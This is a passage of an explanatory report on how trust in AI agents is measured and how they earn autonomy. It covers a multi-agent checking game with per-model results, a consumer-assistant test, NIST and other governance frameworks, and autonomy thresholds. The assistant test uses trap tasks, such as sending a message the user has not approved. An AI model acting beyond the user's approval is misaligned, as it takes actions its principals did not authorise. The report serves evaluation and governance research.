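Agents that work together also have to decide how much to check one another. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how much less an agent checks a teammate once it knows the teammate's record. The idea comes from experimental economics, where researchers infer trust from choices that require people to give something up.

In Chen's game, four agents try to escape by assembling a four-part password. Each has the answer to one puzzle and can pay a coin to check another. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, and if nobody submits one, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents use the model under test, and a script controls the fourth. Chen compares each model with the same model without memory of earlier games, to separate trust from a general tendency to check.

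| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a reliable teammate | Change | After the teammate fails in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

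Chen concludes that trust returns more slowly than it forms. A teammate with a clean record was checked less often within a few games, while checks on one that failed at the start declined only gradually over the next ten games. The averages fit this for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, but Sonnet 4.6 checked equally often with and without the early failure.

The models also aimed a larger share of their checks at a teammate that had failed twice in a row than at one whose two failures came several games apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate after failures in games one and two, compared with 24% after failures in games one and five. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly changed for either model.

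The shop's formula for expected success would treat both histories alike, because it counts failures but ignores their order. The models' response may be reasonable, since two errors in a row may share a cause that is still present, such as an outdated refund rule. But a suspicious agent could keep checking long after somebody had fixed the rule.

More checking didn't make the teams safer in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked most, but only 44% of its agents survived in the scenarios with failures, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Indecision caused 99% of the deaths among Gemini's agents. This result depends heavily on the game's rule that an agent dies when nobody acts, whereas delaying a refund by a day for a second check does much less harm.

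The samples are also small, with five runs per model for the reliable teammate and ten for each pattern of failures, and the puzzles are simple arithmetic. Chen's measure shows whether one agent trusts another but doesn't test whether that trust is deserved. An operator could still use it to find an agent that never stops checking a reliable teammate, or one that stops checking too soon.

### Personal assistants

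Wajo's *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes a test of assistants that buy things, send messages and call businesses in a simulated world. The test runs each task three times and scores the same runs for both trust and task completion. Some tasks contain a trap, such as a message that the user seems to want but hasn't approved. Each trap has a matching task in which the user does approve, so an assistant can't score well by refusing everything.

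Wajo's own assistant, Fo, completed 71% of the errands and passed 94% of the traps. Three general models with basic instructions completed 50% to 64% and passed 59% to 75%. Fo stopped to confirm details more often than it made a mistake. Wajo designed the test and sells the winning product, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The matched pairs are still useful, and the refund shop could write similar pairs of claims, with one before the return deadline and one after it.

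### Do official frameworks set thresholds?

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, covers all kinds of AI systems, including agents. Organisations that follow it assign responsibility for risks, map the context a system works in, measure the risks and manage them. The framework doesn't prescribe how much risk is acceptable, so an operator has to decide how high an error rate to accept from an agent that acts alone.

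NIST has also drafted the TEVV-Athlon framework, a method for evaluating AI systems. According to Pan and colleagues, evaluators follow four stages: they state their objectives, build tests for the particular context, apply the measurements and question the evidence. The framework also leaves the choice of tests to people who know the application.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, compare NIST's framework with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the European Union's AI Act. They find that none prescribes a single model for governing an agent at work as its autonomy increases. They propose four stages: assisted, collaborative, supervised and governed autonomy. An agent advances by demonstrating reliability, and high-risk or low-confidence actions may need a person's approval. But operators set the thresholds,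 and the paper's example of an agent that answers customers' emails is an illustration, not a trial.

It makes sense to let operators set their own thresholds. The refund shop's 95% follows from its own costs of $4 and $80, and a business with different costs would need a different threshold. But an operator may ignore costs that fall on other people. If the shop counts only its own losses, wrongly refusing a claim may look cheap, although the customer loses $45. A regulator could address this without setting one threshold for everybody, for example by requiring operators to include customers' losses and publish their thresholds.

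### Which elements recur?

The table includes AWS's graduated scheme for comparison, because it covers agents in general and has specific rules for promotion and demotion.

| Scheme | Defined task | Outcomes counted | Confidence signal | Severity weight | Threshold | Withdrawal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: harness levels | Yes | Five labels | No | For clutter only | No | No |
| Driving: crash rates | Yes | Crashes per million miles | No | Separate rates by severity | No, only a human benchmark | No |
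| Grids, robots and networks: scorecard | Differs by field | Unsafe actions | No | Yes | No | No |
| Teams of agents: checks | Yes | Checks per game | No | No | No | No |
| Personal assistants: traps | Yes | Traps passed and errands completed | No | No | No | No |
| Business agents: four stages | Yes | Not specified | Yes | High-risk actions may need approval | Yes, set by the operator | Escalation, without numbers |
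| AWS: graduated autonomy | Yes | Last 50 actions | No | Partly, through a safety score | Yes | Yes |

Only two of the schemes have a threshold for granting autonomy, and trial results exist only for schemes without one. There is therefore no evidence from these schemes on whether a particular threshold leads to fewer harmful errors. Confidence signals are also rare, perhaps because an outside observer can count crashes or unsafe actions but often can't see how sure the system was.

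Shared elements don't prove that one scheme was based on another. Chen cites experimental economics as a source of ideas, and Pan and colleagues adapt methods from conventional reliability engineering. Cheng and colleagues compare their gradual stages with the development of self-driving cars. Zhong and Zhu mention OpenAI's work with Codex, but as a sign that industry was independently moving towards similar structures. These sources point to several older fields rather than a common scheme for metering trust.

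### Why doesn't a score carry over?

Wajo gives its assistant 94% for trust, which is the share of traps the assistant passed. Chen measures how one agent treats another and finds that GPT-5.1 checks a trusted teammate 85% less. Neither figure can be converted into crashes per million miles. Al-Refai and colleagues likewise find that test results for a grid agent and a drone planner have "no common unit of evidence".

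A common unit wouldn't be enough, because the same error rate can have very different consequences. The refund agent can act alone with an error rate just below 5%. If each error instead caused a power cut costing $1 million and a review still cost $4, the limit would be one error in 250,000 decisions. Fields also differ in how much time people have to step in. Refund staff can review a doubtful claim the next day, but a drone about to hit a building can't wait for approval, so it needs an automatic fallback instead of a review threshold.

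Even within one field, a result may not predict performance under new conditions. Waymo's injury-crash rate is slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but its reduction compared with human drivers is also larger, at 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix.

Al-Refai and colleagues call trustworthiness one problem seen from four fields, but warn that an agent that is trustworthy in one area may not work well in another. These claims can both be true if the fields share methods rather than scores. They want levels of assurance based on how serious the consequences are, as in aviation and car-making. Such levels would let a grid engineer see how strictly a drone was tested, but the engineer would still have to test the grid agent on grid tasks.

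Suppose the refund shop also wants its agent to pay suppliers' invoices. It can keep its logs, random checks and formulas, but it needs a new definition of an error, a new estimate of what an error costs and a new set of checked decisions. If a wrong payment costs $400 on average and a review still costs $4, the agent needs 381 checked decisions with no errors before the lower end of the interval reaches the new threshold of 99%, compared with 73 for refunds.
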